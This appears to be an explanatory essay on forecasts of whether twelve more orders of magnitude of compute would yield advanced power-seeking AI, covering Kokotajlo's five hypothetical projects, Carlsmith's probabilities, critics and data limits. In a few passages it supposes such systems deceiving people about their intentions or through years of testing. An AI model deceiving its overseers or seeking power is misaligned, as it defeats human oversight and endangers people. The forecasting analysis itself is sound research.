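Developers then breed these bureaucracies. They create 50,000 of them, connect each to the internet and let it make 100 million calls, or about three subjective years if each call counts as one second. They keep and copy the best performers and repeat the process for 50,000 generations.

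Kokotajlo puts the training at 1e34 FLOP and the breeding at about 1e35. He gets the breeding figure by multiplying 50,000 generations by 50,000 bureaucracies, 100 million calls, 1e17 parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter. A commenter pointed out that 6 is the figure for training, which requires a backward pass to adjust the parameters, while running a finished model takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The commenter also noticed that the calculation treats each call as a single token, when even a simple call to a model like GPT-3 could use up to about a thousand. Kokotajlo thanked the commenter for catching the error.

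| Stage | Assumption | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-7 | 6 FLOP per parameter per token | 6e34 FLOP |
| Breeding, as first calculated | 6 FLOP, one token per call | 1.5e35 FLOP |
| Breeding, corrected for running a model | 2 FLOP, one token per call | 5e34 FLOP |
| Breeding, with realistic calls | 2 FLOP, 1,000 tokens per call | 5e37 FLOP |

With the first correction alone, the two stages take 1.1e35 FLOP, almost exactly the budget. With calls of a thousand tokens, the breeding takes 500 times the budget. Developers could cut this to 5e34 FLOP by running about 50 generations instead of 50,000.

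The post doesn't address whether 50 generations would be too few, and another commenter focused a critical review on this omission. The commenter calculated that developers could already have run a small version with GPT-3, using roughly 1,600 generations of 1,600 bureaucracies, for about what GPT-3 cost to train. Nobody had done it, and nobody knew what 50,000 generations would produce that 1,600 would not. The commenter concluded that the post lists the inputs to each project but leaves the reader to fill in the results.

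Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said he had run short of space and time, and had hoped readers would object to particular designs so he could respond. He was also reluctant to argue in public that a specific design for very powerful AI would work. His case for Amp(GPT-7) was that it combines the strengths of neural networks with those of ordinary software, in which programmers build large, reliable functions out of small ones.

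A researcher whose own answer at +12 was 70% doubted this project for another reason. No reader, however clever, can fully predict what comes next in a text. GPT-3 still had plenty of real patterns to learn, but nearly all of a vastly larger model's remaining error would be noise, so training it would use a great deal of compute for very little gain. He expected developers to do something smarter instead.

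The Chinchilla scaling law, published the year after the post, supports the point about noise. Kokotajlo expected GPT-7's loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. But the law puts GPT-3's loss only about 0.3 above a floor of roughly 1.7, so no amount of compute could cut it by more than about 15%. GPT-7 could still be useful, because the loss above the floor could shrink many times over, and the hardest reasoning may lie in that part. Kokotajlo replied that he cared more about the "Amp" than the "7", and that having a smarter option does not show that the original one would fail.

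### Amp(GPT-7) and the agents of 2026

By 2026 many parts of this design were in everyday use. Commercial AI agents searched the web, wrote and ran code, kept notes in text files, and handed parts of a job to other copies of the same model. METR measures task horizons for systems that run a language model in a loop with tools. Kokotajlo's only evidence in 2021 was GPT-3 and some demonstrations by its users, but he was right that a text predictor could be the main component of an agent.

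However, developers got there mostly by training the model itself, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and then giving it fairly simple tools. They did not breed tens of thousands of bureaucracies over thousands of generations, as in his scenario, and their models were far smaller than GPT-7.

The comparison partly supports his case, since useful agents of this general type needed much less than 1e35 FLOP. It is weaker evidence about the thought experiment, because those agents also depend on training methods developed after 2020. Readers who agree with Scott Alexander that these methods were not a paradigm shift will give the comparison more weight. The agents of 2026 also had not matched the bureaucracy that Kokotajlo imagined, which pursues a goal for three subjective years.

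### Crystal Nights

The third project is for people who suspect that today's networks lack something essential. Developers build a virtual world the size of a planet, fill it with simple creatures with varied bodies and minds, and let them evolve until something intelligent appears.

Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution is 1e41 FLOP, so Kokotajlo has to do it a million times more efficiently. He has several ideas for this:

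- Start with large-brained land animals instead of the first creatures with neurons.
- Make big brains cheap to grow and feed, and perhaps let parents pass on some of what they have learned.
- Raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck or wastes its effort on something like ever larger antlers.
- Select directly for intelligence, for example with monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

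Kokotajlo puts a number only on the first idea, which he thinks might save one or two orders of magnitude. The other ideas would have to save the remaining four or five. Dog breeding shows that deliberate selection can work much faster than natural selection, but nobody has bred an animal for general intelligence, so it is hard to say how much selecting for it would save. The target is also uncertain, since an earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Kokotajlo mentions, runs from 1e38 to 1e51 FLOP. That would leave a gap of three to sixteen orders of magnitude. Simulating the world would take additional compute.

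He was not worried about getting the physics right. He argued that a creature can become intelligent in a world with simplified laws, as long as the world is complex in the right ways.

In a later exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo wondered how many chimpanzees a breeding program would need to produce a species as intelligent as humans. He suggested that if the answer is less than a trillion, and OmegaStar is about as smart as a chimpanzee, then evolving something smarter from OmegaStar looks feasible. Carlsmith answered that starting from a chimpanzee assumes a huge part of what the project has to achieve. He also doubted that seeming smarter than a chimpanzee in conversation is a good test, because GPT-3 would plausibly pass it and chimpanzees cannot talk.

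### Skunkworks

The fourth project applies the extra compute to engineering by scaling up a method that NASA had already used to design antennas for a small spacecraft. A program generated designs, simulated how each would perform, altered the best ones and repeated the process. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of antennas evolved this way reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional antennas from a contractor. The evolved design also took about three person-months of work instead of five.

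Kokotajlo gives each simulation a million times more compute and has the program try 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations. Together these use the full trillionfold increase in compute. A copy of OmegaStar might guide the search. He suggests the results could include molecular machines, or weapons of mass destruction that small states and private groups could build, but he says he isn't sure the project would be a big deal.

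A commenter who worked in aerospace said that many problems in the field, such as how propellant sloshes around in a tank in zero gravity, lacked good experimental data, and that more computing power does not help a simulation whose equations nobody has been able to check. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks. He still argued that engineers already get useful results from imperfect simulations and would get more useful ones with a trillion times the compute.

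### Neuromorph

The last project starts from a scan of a human brain. Scanners in 2020 could not record a brain in enough detail to copy it, so developers fill in the missing details with random but biologically plausible guesses. They run the simulated brain for a year to see whether it learns anything, then adjust the guesses and try again.

Simulating one neuron for one second with a detailed standard model takes about 1.2 million FLOP, so a whole brain takes about 1e17 FLOP per simulated second. A simulated year takes roughly 3e24 FLOP, which Kokotajlo rounds up to 1e25. Simulating 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains therefore takes 1e35 FLOP by his figure, or about 3e34 without the rounding.

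Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had done this for a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Running them for a simulated day, with 100 generations of 100 worms, would take about 3e17 FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time. Even so, researchers seemed to have failed to produce a simulated worm as capable as a real one.

Kokotajlo replied that he only wanted something that works, not a copy of a particular brain, and that researchers had used an evolutionary search in 2005 to produce a simulation with some wormlike behavior. He also argued that worms are harder to simulate, neuron for neuron, than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes may give each neuron its own instructions. The human genome is far too small to do that for a human brain, so it must rely on more general rules.

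Shah was not convinced. Even if worms were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. He expected developers to find that they had left many details unspecified, such as how to connect the neurons to each other or to their inputs. He thought guessing would produce gibberish and searching through every possibility would take more compute than they had. A former neuroscientist in the same discussion was much more hopeful and thought that existing brain simulation projects could succeed with far fewer than twelve orders of magnitude more compute.

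Shah's argument seems stronger here. The reply about genes may explain part of the difficulty, but a method meant to work on 86 billion neurons should have had some success with 302. Kokotajlo called Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed. He still gave it more than a 50% chance, though he said Shah's comments were lowering his estimate.

### Which of the five would be APS systems

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, asked how a game player or a text predictor would transform anything. Kokotajlo replied that OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would both be APS systems in Carlsmith's sense. He expected them to automate a significant part of the economy, speed up AI research, and be capable of deceiving people about their intentions. Stein-Perlman remained unsure, especially about how much OmegaStar would behave like an agent.

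GPT-7 alone would probably fail the planning condition, one of Carlsmith's three, because it would have no objectives of its own. The loop around it adds objectives and planning. A bureaucracy with a file of goals makes plans and carries them out, and the breeding selects the bureaucracies that do this well. Their knowledge of how power works would come from the text GPT-7 was trained on.

OmegaStar might have the opposite gap. It would pursue objectives in thousands of games, but a system that knows only games lacks strategic awareness for the same reason AlphaGo does. Kokotajlo adds text and conversations at the end, almost as a way of using up compute, but OmegaStar would need them to count as advanced agentic AI. It also might not make long-term plans. Kokotajlo noted that AlphaStar seemed to rely more on rules of thumb, because opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating the same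 stupid mistake.

Creatures from Crystal Nights would presumably plan, since they would have to find food and outwit rivals. But they would know only their virtual planet at first, and would become strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense only after someone taught them about ours. Kokotajlo suggests that the monoliths could teach them English. A successful Neuromorph might or might not have these traits, depending on what its developers selected for, although he imagined it as enough of an agent to be transformative. Skunkworks is a tool that searches for a better rocket engine without modeling the consequences of having one, unless the copy of OmegaStar that runs the search has its own objectives.

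### From five projects to one probability

With several separate projects, the chance that at least one works can be very high even if no single project is very likely to succeed. If each of the five had an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be about 97%. Kokotajlo thought each would probably succeed, which makes his inside view of 99% easy to understand.

But they are not independent. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rely on large networks continuing to improve with size, and Skunkworks may use a copy of OmegaStar to do its searching. Kokotajlo later conceded to Carlsmith that Neuromorph and Skunkworks add only a little to the total, partly because someone could have made much the same case for them in earlier decades. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the two large networks. Crystal Nights is a fallback, but nobody can estimate the compute it would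 need to within several orders of magnitude.

The list is also incomplete. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested using the compute to search for better learning algorithms, arguing that learned algorithms will eventually outperform those people design. Kokotajlo invited him to write it up as a sixth project. It may be the most promising of the six, although it strains the premise of the thought experiment, because developers would start with the techniques of 2020 and finish with new ones.

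In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Joe Collman, Jérémy Perret and a co-author found Kokotajlo's scenarios worrying and broadly agreed that these scenarios should move probability toward lower amounts of compute. But they thought the descriptions too often just applied a known technique to a bigger model with more data and assumed the result would be transformative. Much of the supporting argument was in works that Kokotajlo linked to but did not summarize.

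The post is thus better at showing the scale of the projects that 1e35 FLOP would allow than at showing what those projects would achieve. It gives someone who answered 50% without picturing any projects a good reason to reconsider, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who pictured them and still doubted that they would work. Cotra may belong to neither group. According to Kokotajlo, she told him that 80% also seemed plausible to her but that she adjusted it downward for biases and unknown unknowns.

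### What the higher number does to the date

To see how much the disagreement mattered, Kokotajlo took Cotra's distribution and raised the part below 1e35 FLOP from 50% to 80%, keeping its shape. This multiplies every probability in that part by 1.6, so an amount of compute that had a 30% chance of being enough now has a 48% chance. In Cotra's forecast, developers pass the 30% point a little after 2040 and the 50% point a little after 2050, so the median moves about ten years earlier. When he discussed the same calculation with his reviewers, Kokotajlo put the new median in the late 2030s.

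He considered this estimate conservative, since his own answer at the time was 90%, not 80%. Keeping the shape of the curve also makes the probability drop sharply at 1e35 FLOP, which nobody has a reason to expect. Smoothing out the drop while keeping 80% below 1e35 FLOP would move some probability to lower amounts of compute and bring the date forward again.

The ten-year shift in the median depends on raising the probability assigned to every amount below 1e35 FLOP in the same proportion. A reader could instead conclude that 1e35 FLOP is very likely enough but that 1e30 is still very likely too little, in which case the median would move much less.

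## Carlsmith: 65 percent at twelve, 25 percent at six

Carlsmith came up with his numbers while replying to Kokotajlo. Open Philanthropy had asked outside readers to review a draft of his report on power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, expected APS systems around 2030. He pressed Carlsmith to say how likely they were by then and cited the +12 post as a reason for a high probability.

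Carlsmith's report did not focus on dates. After reading the post, he replied with "a quick pass at some probabilities" for 2020 techniques, warning that he was making them up as he went along and expected them to change.

### Three routes to 65%

Carlsmith divided the ways of succeeding with at most 1e35 FLOP into three categories and estimated how likely each was to work if the earlier ones had failed.

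| Route | Chance of working if the earlier routes fail | Percentage points added | Chance that nothing has worked yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up and fine-tuning short-horizon systems | 35% | 35 | 65% |
| Longer-horizon training or evolution-like selection | 40% | 26 | 39% |
| Anything else | 10% | 4 | 35% |

If a, b and c are the three percentages in the second column, the total is:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 1 − 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.65

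The short-horizon route is roughly Kokotajlo's GPT-7 with some further training on the tasks its developers care about. Carlsmith agreed that if this works at the model sizes Kokotajlo had in mind, 1e35 FLOP is probably enough. His 35% is therefore mainly a judgment about whether this kind of training can produce an APS system at all. He said a lot of his probability on early dates came from this route.

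The longer-horizon route covers OmegaStar and projects like it. Carlsmith found it less clear what a brain-sized network would gain from playing 30,000 games, but he granted that 1e35 FLOP leaves a lot of room for slower feedback and for selection among many candidates. He gave this route a 40% chance assuming short-horizon training had failed, even though that failure would make him more pessimistic about scaling up 2020 methods in general.

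The remaining 10% is mostly for ideas nobody had listed. He expected brain scans made with 2020 technology to provide almost nothing that neural networks could not learn anyway, so Neuromorph would work only if the other routes did. Skunkworks might help indirectly, for example by designing better hardware.

Carlsmith did not derive these figures from Cotra's anchors, but they can be compared with the rough version of her mixture that gave 49% at +12. If we remove the short-horizon anchor from that mixture, about 41% of what is left lies at or below 1e35 FLOP, close to Carlsmith's 40%. The match is probably a coincidence, but it means he was no more optimistic than Cotra about the slower kinds of training. Most of the gap between them comes from their judgments about short-horizon training, which contributes about 14 points to her total and 35 to his.

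### How much each guess matters

| Change to the estimate | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Longer-horizon route cut from 40% to 20% | 53% |
| Short-horizon route raised from 35% to 50% | 73% |
| "Anything else" doubled to 20% | 69% |
| "Anything else" removed | 61% |

Carlsmith would reach Kokotajlo's lower figure of 80% if he raised his probability for the short-horizon route from 35% to about 63% and changed nothing else. He would reach Cotra's 50% if he instead lowered his probability for the longer-horizon route from 40% to about 15%. Both would be large changes of opinion, but neither would be strange for someone who had come up with the numbers in one sitting.

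He had already changed these estimates once. In an earlier version of his reply, he gave the short-horizon route 25% and the total was 55%, as he and Kokotajlo mention in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Combining that 25% with his current figures for the other two routes gives a total of about 60%, so the short-horizon change explains only about half of the increase, and he must also have raised his estimate for at least one other route. The total rose ten points within a single exchange, which is two-thirds of the gap between his final answer and Cotra's.

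Carlsmith worried that the exercise did not keep track of how the routes depend on each other. GPT-7 and OmegaStar are both about the size of a human brain, so if the comparison with the brain gives too low a figure, both could fail for the same reason. His calculation allows for this only if the 40% is his probability for longer-horizon training given that short-horizon training has failed. If it was instead his overall probability for longer-horizon training, and longer-horizon training works whenever short-horizon training does, the two routes together would give 40%, and the last 10% would raise the total to only 46%. He thought Cotra's model handled this better because it draws many random values for its uncertain inputs and so carries some of this uncertainty through to the result.

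The total also depends on how the routes are divided. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance who also reviewed the report, multiplied his probabilities for the six steps of Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe and got 0.4%. He was surprised, because he would have guessed a couple of percent, and he suspected that requiring so many steps had lowered the result. Adding up alternatives can raise it. If Carlsmith had split "anything else" into five separate ideas and given each a 10% chance after the previous ones failed, each figure would have looked reasonable, but his total would have been 77%.

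### The figure for +6

Carlsmith gave a probability of 25% for 1e29 FLOP or less. He did not divide this among the three routes, and said only that he thought it compatible with spreading his 65% reasonably smoothly over the range. He and Kokotajlo also argued about how much probability a forecaster who is confident at +12 orders of magnitude must assign to +6.

The same rough version of Cotra's mixture puts about 5% at or below 1e29, so Carlsmith's 25% at +6 is five times her figure, while his answer at +12 is only about a third higher than hers. Greater confidence than Cotra's in short-horizon training would produce this pattern, because that training needs the least compute of the neural network anchors.

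Carlsmith then subtracted five percentage points, which gave a probability of about 20% for APS systems by 2030. Kokotajlo had assumed that developers could afford the equivalent of 1e29 FLOP by then, but Carlsmith doubted that they would have finished the routine groundwork needed to use it well, or persuaded their institutions to pay for it. He was not sure that anyone would spend $50 billion on a single training run by 2030, even if a run of that size would work. The thought experiment gives everyone faster computers, but in reality much of the growth in compute would come from larger budgets, and investors might not see convincing results until someone had already spent the money.

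The 20% felt high to Carlsmith compared with his usual thinking, though not wildly so. It excluded any new techniques beyond the modest algorithmic progress Kokotajlo had assumed. Kokotajlo's own figure was 50%, and he said the difference was small for practical decisions. Carlsmith thought it could well affect what people should do, especially if early arrival makes the systems more dangerous.

### Testing the method on earlier eras

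More broadly, Carlsmith complained that a trillion sounds enormous and that the post's enthusiastic tone encourages readers to treat this as evidence. He suggested that forecasters test the method by imagining themselves in earlier periods, without knowing what happened next, and asking what probability they would have given to success at each millionfold increase in the compute of the largest AI experiment. If the method would always have produced high probabilities, it is a bad method.

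How damaging this would be depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose compute had already grown a millionfold three times without producing advanced AI. If the forecaster had given a 25% chance of success each time, three failures in a row would have had a 42% chance of happening, so they would count little against the forecast. If the forecaster had said 65% each time, that chance would have been only 4%.

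Carlsmith acknowledged that the method might pass, and that 2020 differed from earlier periods in relevant ways. Models were approaching various estimates of the brain's size and computation, and researchers had conspicuous successes to extrapolate from and had measured the gains from scale.

Kokotajlo replied that a trillion felt like nothing at all to him, rather than large, which was why he had described particular projects. He thought his method would not have misled people in the past, because they would have had no scaling trends to extend. He expected that if he had sent leading AI researchers a description of Amp(GPT-7) in 2010, they would have said that it probably could not even produce grammatical English, and wondered why he kept mentioning its size. He thought that no one could have used the method to predict that advanced AI was near until around 2015, and then only a very perceptive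 observer.

He added that training compute grew slowly before 2010, by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude per decade, so even someone 80% confident in +12 would then have expected a long wait. This is a good defense of the dates, but Carlsmith had asked about the probability at a given amount of compute, and only the argument from scaling trends helps with that question.

That argument was also the least developed part of Kokotajlo's case. He wanted to extend existing performance trends to models of GPT-7's size, then account for abilities that had appeared as models grew, such as applying what they learned in one task to another or picking up a new task from a few examples. He expected those abilities to improve and new ones to appear. But he admitted that he had not written the argument out anywhere, even to his own satisfaction, and might be overrating it.

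Carlsmith's evidence on the other side came from DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a large language model from 2021. DeepMind found that size helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other subjects, and that smaller models did better on some tests. Carlsmith pointed out that other results made the finding on mathematics less clear. Later models became much better at mathematics, but developers had also changed how they trained them, so this progress does not show what size alone would have achieved.

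Carlsmith's 35% is easier to interpret given that he, like Kokotajlo, expected the scaling trends to continue for a while. He could expect prediction to keep improving in line with those trends and still think the resulting model would more likely than not fall short of an APS system, even after fine-tuning.

The proposed test is hard to score in any case. Computers became much more powerful after 2010, but researchers also invented new methods, including the transformer, so the success of language models is poor evidence about what the methods of 2010 would have done with a trillion times more compute. The test can usefully show whether a forecaster would have been consistent, but there are no correct answers from history to check the forecasts against.

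### The other 65%

Carlsmith reached his separate 65%, for APS systems becoming feasible before 2070, without adding up routes. In the original report he listed some existing forecasts and then stated his own view:

- Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of more than 65% by 2070.
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI).
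- AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median probability above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labor by the same year.

Carlsmith advised against putting much weight on the survey because its answers were so inconsistent. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but thought anything under about 10% would be "weirdly confident".

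The following figures are the reviewers' answers to this question for 2070. Not all of them answered the question about +12, so these figures shouldn't be read as estimates for it.

| Reviewer | APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 |
|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% |
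| Ben Levinstein | 75% |
| David Thorstad | 75% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% |
| Nate Soares | 85% |
| Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 90% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | more than 99% |

The last answer is doubtful, because the reviewer may have meant 0.99%. If we take it at face value, the median is 70%, close to Carlsmith's own figure, but the range is so wide that the median is not very informative. Open Philanthropy also chose the reviewers for their comments, so they are not a sample of any larger group.

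The low answers are more informative, because some of them bear on whether more compute would help. Wallace, a philosopher, suspected that people will have to understand an AI's goals and motivations before they can build an APS system. He doubted that anyone would teach goals through something as crude as training data. If he is right, 2020 techniques lack an essential idea that extra compute would not supply.

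Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave APS systems a much lower probability than very powerful AI in general. He thought long-range strategic planning would be far harder to achieve than a human-level language model. Carlsmith replied that he was indeed forecasting something more advanced than that. They may disagree partly because of the definition. Aschenbrenner had in mind planning good enough to deceive people through years of testing and use, whereas Carlsmith's definition requires only that a system understand the effects of gaining power about as well as a person does. But someone who agreed with Aschenbrenner would still want to lower the 35% for short-horizon systems.

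Garfinkel gave no separate argument for his 30%, but in his answers to the same *Alignment report reviewer questions* he questioned what counts as one system. Carlsmith's examples of powerful tasks include engineering, which people usually do in large groups. Thousands of people, with many pieces of software, have worked on the International Space Station. Garfinkel expected AI to take over such work through many separate parts, and he suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of models. Carlsmith wanted to include such networks, partly so that people who expected them would not conclude that none of his concerns applied. Including them makes the target easier to reach, because developers at +12 could combine many models instead of putting every skill into one.

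Carlsmith's two figures of 65% are somewhat inconsistent. In Cotra's forecast, developers can afford the equivalent of 1e35 FLOP a little after 2050. If that is right and 2020 techniques have a 65% chance of being enough at that level, the probability by 2070 should be higher than 65%, because developers would have almost two more decades and all the methods invented since 2020. Carlsmith noticed a similar problem. He said that his +12 answer might raise his overall forecast, which counted in favor of Kokotajlo's argument, but that it also made him wonder whether the exercise was distorting his judgment. He could make the figures consistent by raising the 2070 figure, lowering the +12 figure, or expecting compute to grow more slowly than Cotra did.

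He returned to the 2070 question in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), which reports forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events over shorter periods. They first made forecasts alone, then questioned each other's views as a team, and updated their answers in May 2023. Their median for APS systems by 2070 was 80%, compared with his 65%. But they gave 40% for AGI by the same year.

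Carlsmith noted that the two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, though he was unsure whether the difference justified such a large gap. Some gap makes sense, since an APS system need not be good at everything. For the same reason, the probability of AGI at +12 could be much lower than his 65%.

In that post he still gave 65% as his report's figure for 2070, and he did not revise it or mention the +12 estimate. In May 2022 he had already raised his overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. Expecting APS systems sooner cannot fully explain that increase, because with his original figures for the other five steps, even certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would bring the total to only about 8%.

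## The case that more compute would not be enough

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith all gave at least even odds that twelve more orders of magnitude of training compute would be enough. Some critics think the odds are much lower, and others doubt that anyone knows enough to give odds.

### How compute would become capability

The most detailed criticism of Kokotajlo's post came from the commenter who pointed out that developers could already have bred a small population of bureaucracies with GPT-3. The commenter liked his general approach. Forecasters usually pick a technology and ask how much compute it would need, which assumes that building it would be a sensible use of that compute. Starting with a fixed amount of compute and asking what people could do with it makes easier options more visible.

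But the Skunkworks example supports the commenter's complaint that the post leaves out the results, because the reader has to guess what engineers would get from the extra simulation. The commenter thought Kokotajlo could have replaced all five examples with one sentence listing the kinds of research developers could scale up.

Kokotajlo's breeding project has about 31 times as many generations as the version GPT-3 could have run, 31 times as many bureaucracies in each generation, and 10,000 times as many calls for each bureaucracy. How much these increases help depends on how the search behaves, and that information is missing.

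If improvements do not build on each other, breeding amounts to picking the best of many random candidates. If the candidates' quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,600 will be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 50,000 about 4.2. The best candidate would then be only 25% further above average, despite 31 times more candidates. If each generation instead improves on the last by the same amount, 31 times more generations would bring 31 times the improvement. A forecaster could test which is closer to the truth by running small searches of several sizes, but the post reports no such measurements.

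Kokotajlo said in his reply that he could have made much the same case with +6, though not with +3.

Rohin Shah, who had criticized Neuromorph, had similar doubts about the other four projects. He argued that people do not usually design things much better than evolution does, and that evolution used a great deal of computation to produce the brain, so matching it with current technology might well take more than twelve orders of magnitude of additional compute. He also thought that every ambitious project has a few very difficult details that people discover only when they attempt it. Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", and expected a disappointing attempt to perform about as well as an ordinary network of the same size. That is a good reason not to expect gibberish, but an ordinary network of that size may not be enough.

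### Whether anyone can state a probability

Yudkowsky's objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* applies to any estimate of the compute needed for advanced AI, high or low. A forecaster may guess one relevant fact correctly, but the answer usually depends on several others, and not knowing just one of them can ruin the forecast. He thinks people can sometimes predict that something will happen eventually without knowing how, and that advanced AI is one such case, but predicting how much compute it needs is much more specific.

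The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second and that computers would be that fast by 2010. Even if both estimates were right, he could not have inferred from them whether anyone in 2010 would know how to program such a computer to think.

This is a reason to distrust the probability estimates, but not to prefer a low one. Suppose someone knows only that the compute requirement lies between 1e23 and 1e47 FLOP, and spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. The probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough is then 50%. If the range extends to 1e59, it drops to 33%. The answer depends on where the range ends, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that such numbers mostly reflect the forecaster's assumptions. But people who refuse to give a number still have to make plans, and anyone who plans as though twelve more orders of magnitude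 would not be enough is relying on the probability being low.

### The failures Kokotajlo considered

When Kokotajlo lowered his answer from 90% to 80%, he listed the ways twelve orders of magnitude more training compute might not be enough and gave each a rough probability.

| Reason for failure | Kokotajlo's probability | Chance of success after including it |
|---|---|---|
| Both large networks fail (15%) and so do the other projects (30%) | about 5% | 95% |
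| Transformative tasks need training with very slow feedback | 10% | about 85% |
| Unknown unknowns | 5% | about 80% |

The first reason is that the gains described by the scaling laws might level off. Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that they would do so within about six orders of magnitude, and an 80% chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail if they did. He assumed that OmegaStar would probably fail too. Multiplying the two figures gives 16%, which is presumably where his 15% comes from, although he wrote "Crystal Nights" where he seems to have meant Amp(GPT-7).

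He mentioned LSTMs, which many researchers used for text before transformers, as a possible precedent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind later in the passage because they made poor use of what came earlier. An online commenter suggested more generally that each algorithm turns compute into performance efficiently only over a certain range, and that newer algorithms are better largely because their range is wider. If so, 2020 techniques could follow their scaling laws for years and still stop using added compute efficiently well before 1e35 FLOP.

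Kokotajlo used the chance that the trend levels off by +6 orders of magnitude because he cared most about dates. For the question about +12, the trend has to continue twice as far. If it has a 20% chance of ending in each half, the chance that it ends before +12 is 36%, and the chance that the large networks fail rises from about 15% to 29%. He said someone could fairly easily persuade him that the figure was 40%.

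The second reason is that Cotra's framework of training horizons might be much more reliable than he thought, in which case twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would produce impressive chatbots but nothing transformative. He considered this unlikely because the framework would have to be an "Iron Law of Learning" that also prevented the bureaucracies and the evolved creatures from being transformative.

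Kokotajlo's total also depends on his estimate of a 30% chance that the remaining projects fail if the large networks do. That estimate looks too low, since he later agreed with Carlsmith that Neuromorph and Skunkworks add little, and nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how much compute Crystal Nights would need. If the chance is 80% instead, his total drops from about 80% to 75%. If the large networks also have a 40% chance of failing, it drops to 58%, which is lower than Carlsmith's answer. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his general view and still end up between Cotra and Carlsmith.

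Cotra had lowered her answer because projects tend to be harder than they look. Kokotajlo refused to lower his further on those grounds. He thought the wish to seem respectable and the reluctance to believe strange things were stronger biases, and that they made forecasts too low.

### The supply of data

Kokotajlo put a shortage of data among the unknown unknowns, which he gave a combined probability of 5%. A data shortage probably deserves more than a share of that 5%, because the Compute Fairy supplies faster processors, memory and bandwidth but no more human-written text.

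*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already accounts for training on the same text several times. Kokotajlo's GPT-7 needs 1e17 pieces of data, over 300 times as much.

He meant to include video and audio, which add to the available data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* counts these and estimates that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030. GPT-7 would need 1e17 tokens, five times the upper figure. If a second of video is worth 30 tokens, as Villalobos and colleagues assume, that is about 100 million years of video.

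| Data | Tokens | Multiple of usable public text |
|---|---|---|
| Usable public text | 3e14 | 1 |
| Text, images, video and audio by 2030 | 4e14 to 2e16 | 1.3 to 67 |
| Kokotajlo's GPT-7 | 1e17 | about 330 |
| A run of 1e35 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter | about 6e17 | about 1,900 |

The last row uses the ratio that Villalobos and colleagues take from the Chinchilla work. At that ratio, public text is enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP, just short of +6. Developers can go further by training a larger model on the same data, but in the researchers' simple model this adds at most about two orders of magnitude before the gains level off. With the other kinds of data, Epoch AI's upper estimate allows a run of 2e32 FLOP, a little over +9.

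Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger model cannot make up for limited text, because one part of the loss depends only on the amount of data. With 300 trillion tokens, that part is about 0.036. GPT-3's loss was roughly 0.3 above the lowest value the formula allows, so with this much text the excess could shrink by a factor of at most eight or nine. With unlimited data, a trillionfold increase in compute would shrink it by a factor of about 70. In Epoch's Direct Approach, an ideal judge could tell the text-limited model from a human expert after about 60 tokens, while the central estimate for a transformative model was 400.

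If this ruled out Carlsmith's short-horizon route entirely and left his other figures unchanged, his total would drop from 65% to 46%. It would affect OmegaStar much less, because a system that plays games produces new data as it plays.

### What synthetic data can replace

Developers with 1e35 FLOP could easily generate their own training text. A model with 1e15 parameters would need about 2e32 FLOP, or 0.2% of the budget, to generate 1e17 tokens. The difficulty is making the text worth learning from. A model that only imitates its own output learns no new facts about the world, and it may copy its mistakes and lose the less common parts of what people write.

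Villalobos and colleagues found that by 2024 synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Two years later, Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, which discusses the *AI Index Report 2026*, reported that mixing synthetic and real text can speed up training but produces models no better than those trained on high-quality real text. It also reported that training on synthetic text alone works only for narrower or smaller systems.

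Developers also can't keep reusing the same training data. According to the slides of *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), repetition starts to harm an ordinary model after about four passes through the data. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the limit is about two passes.

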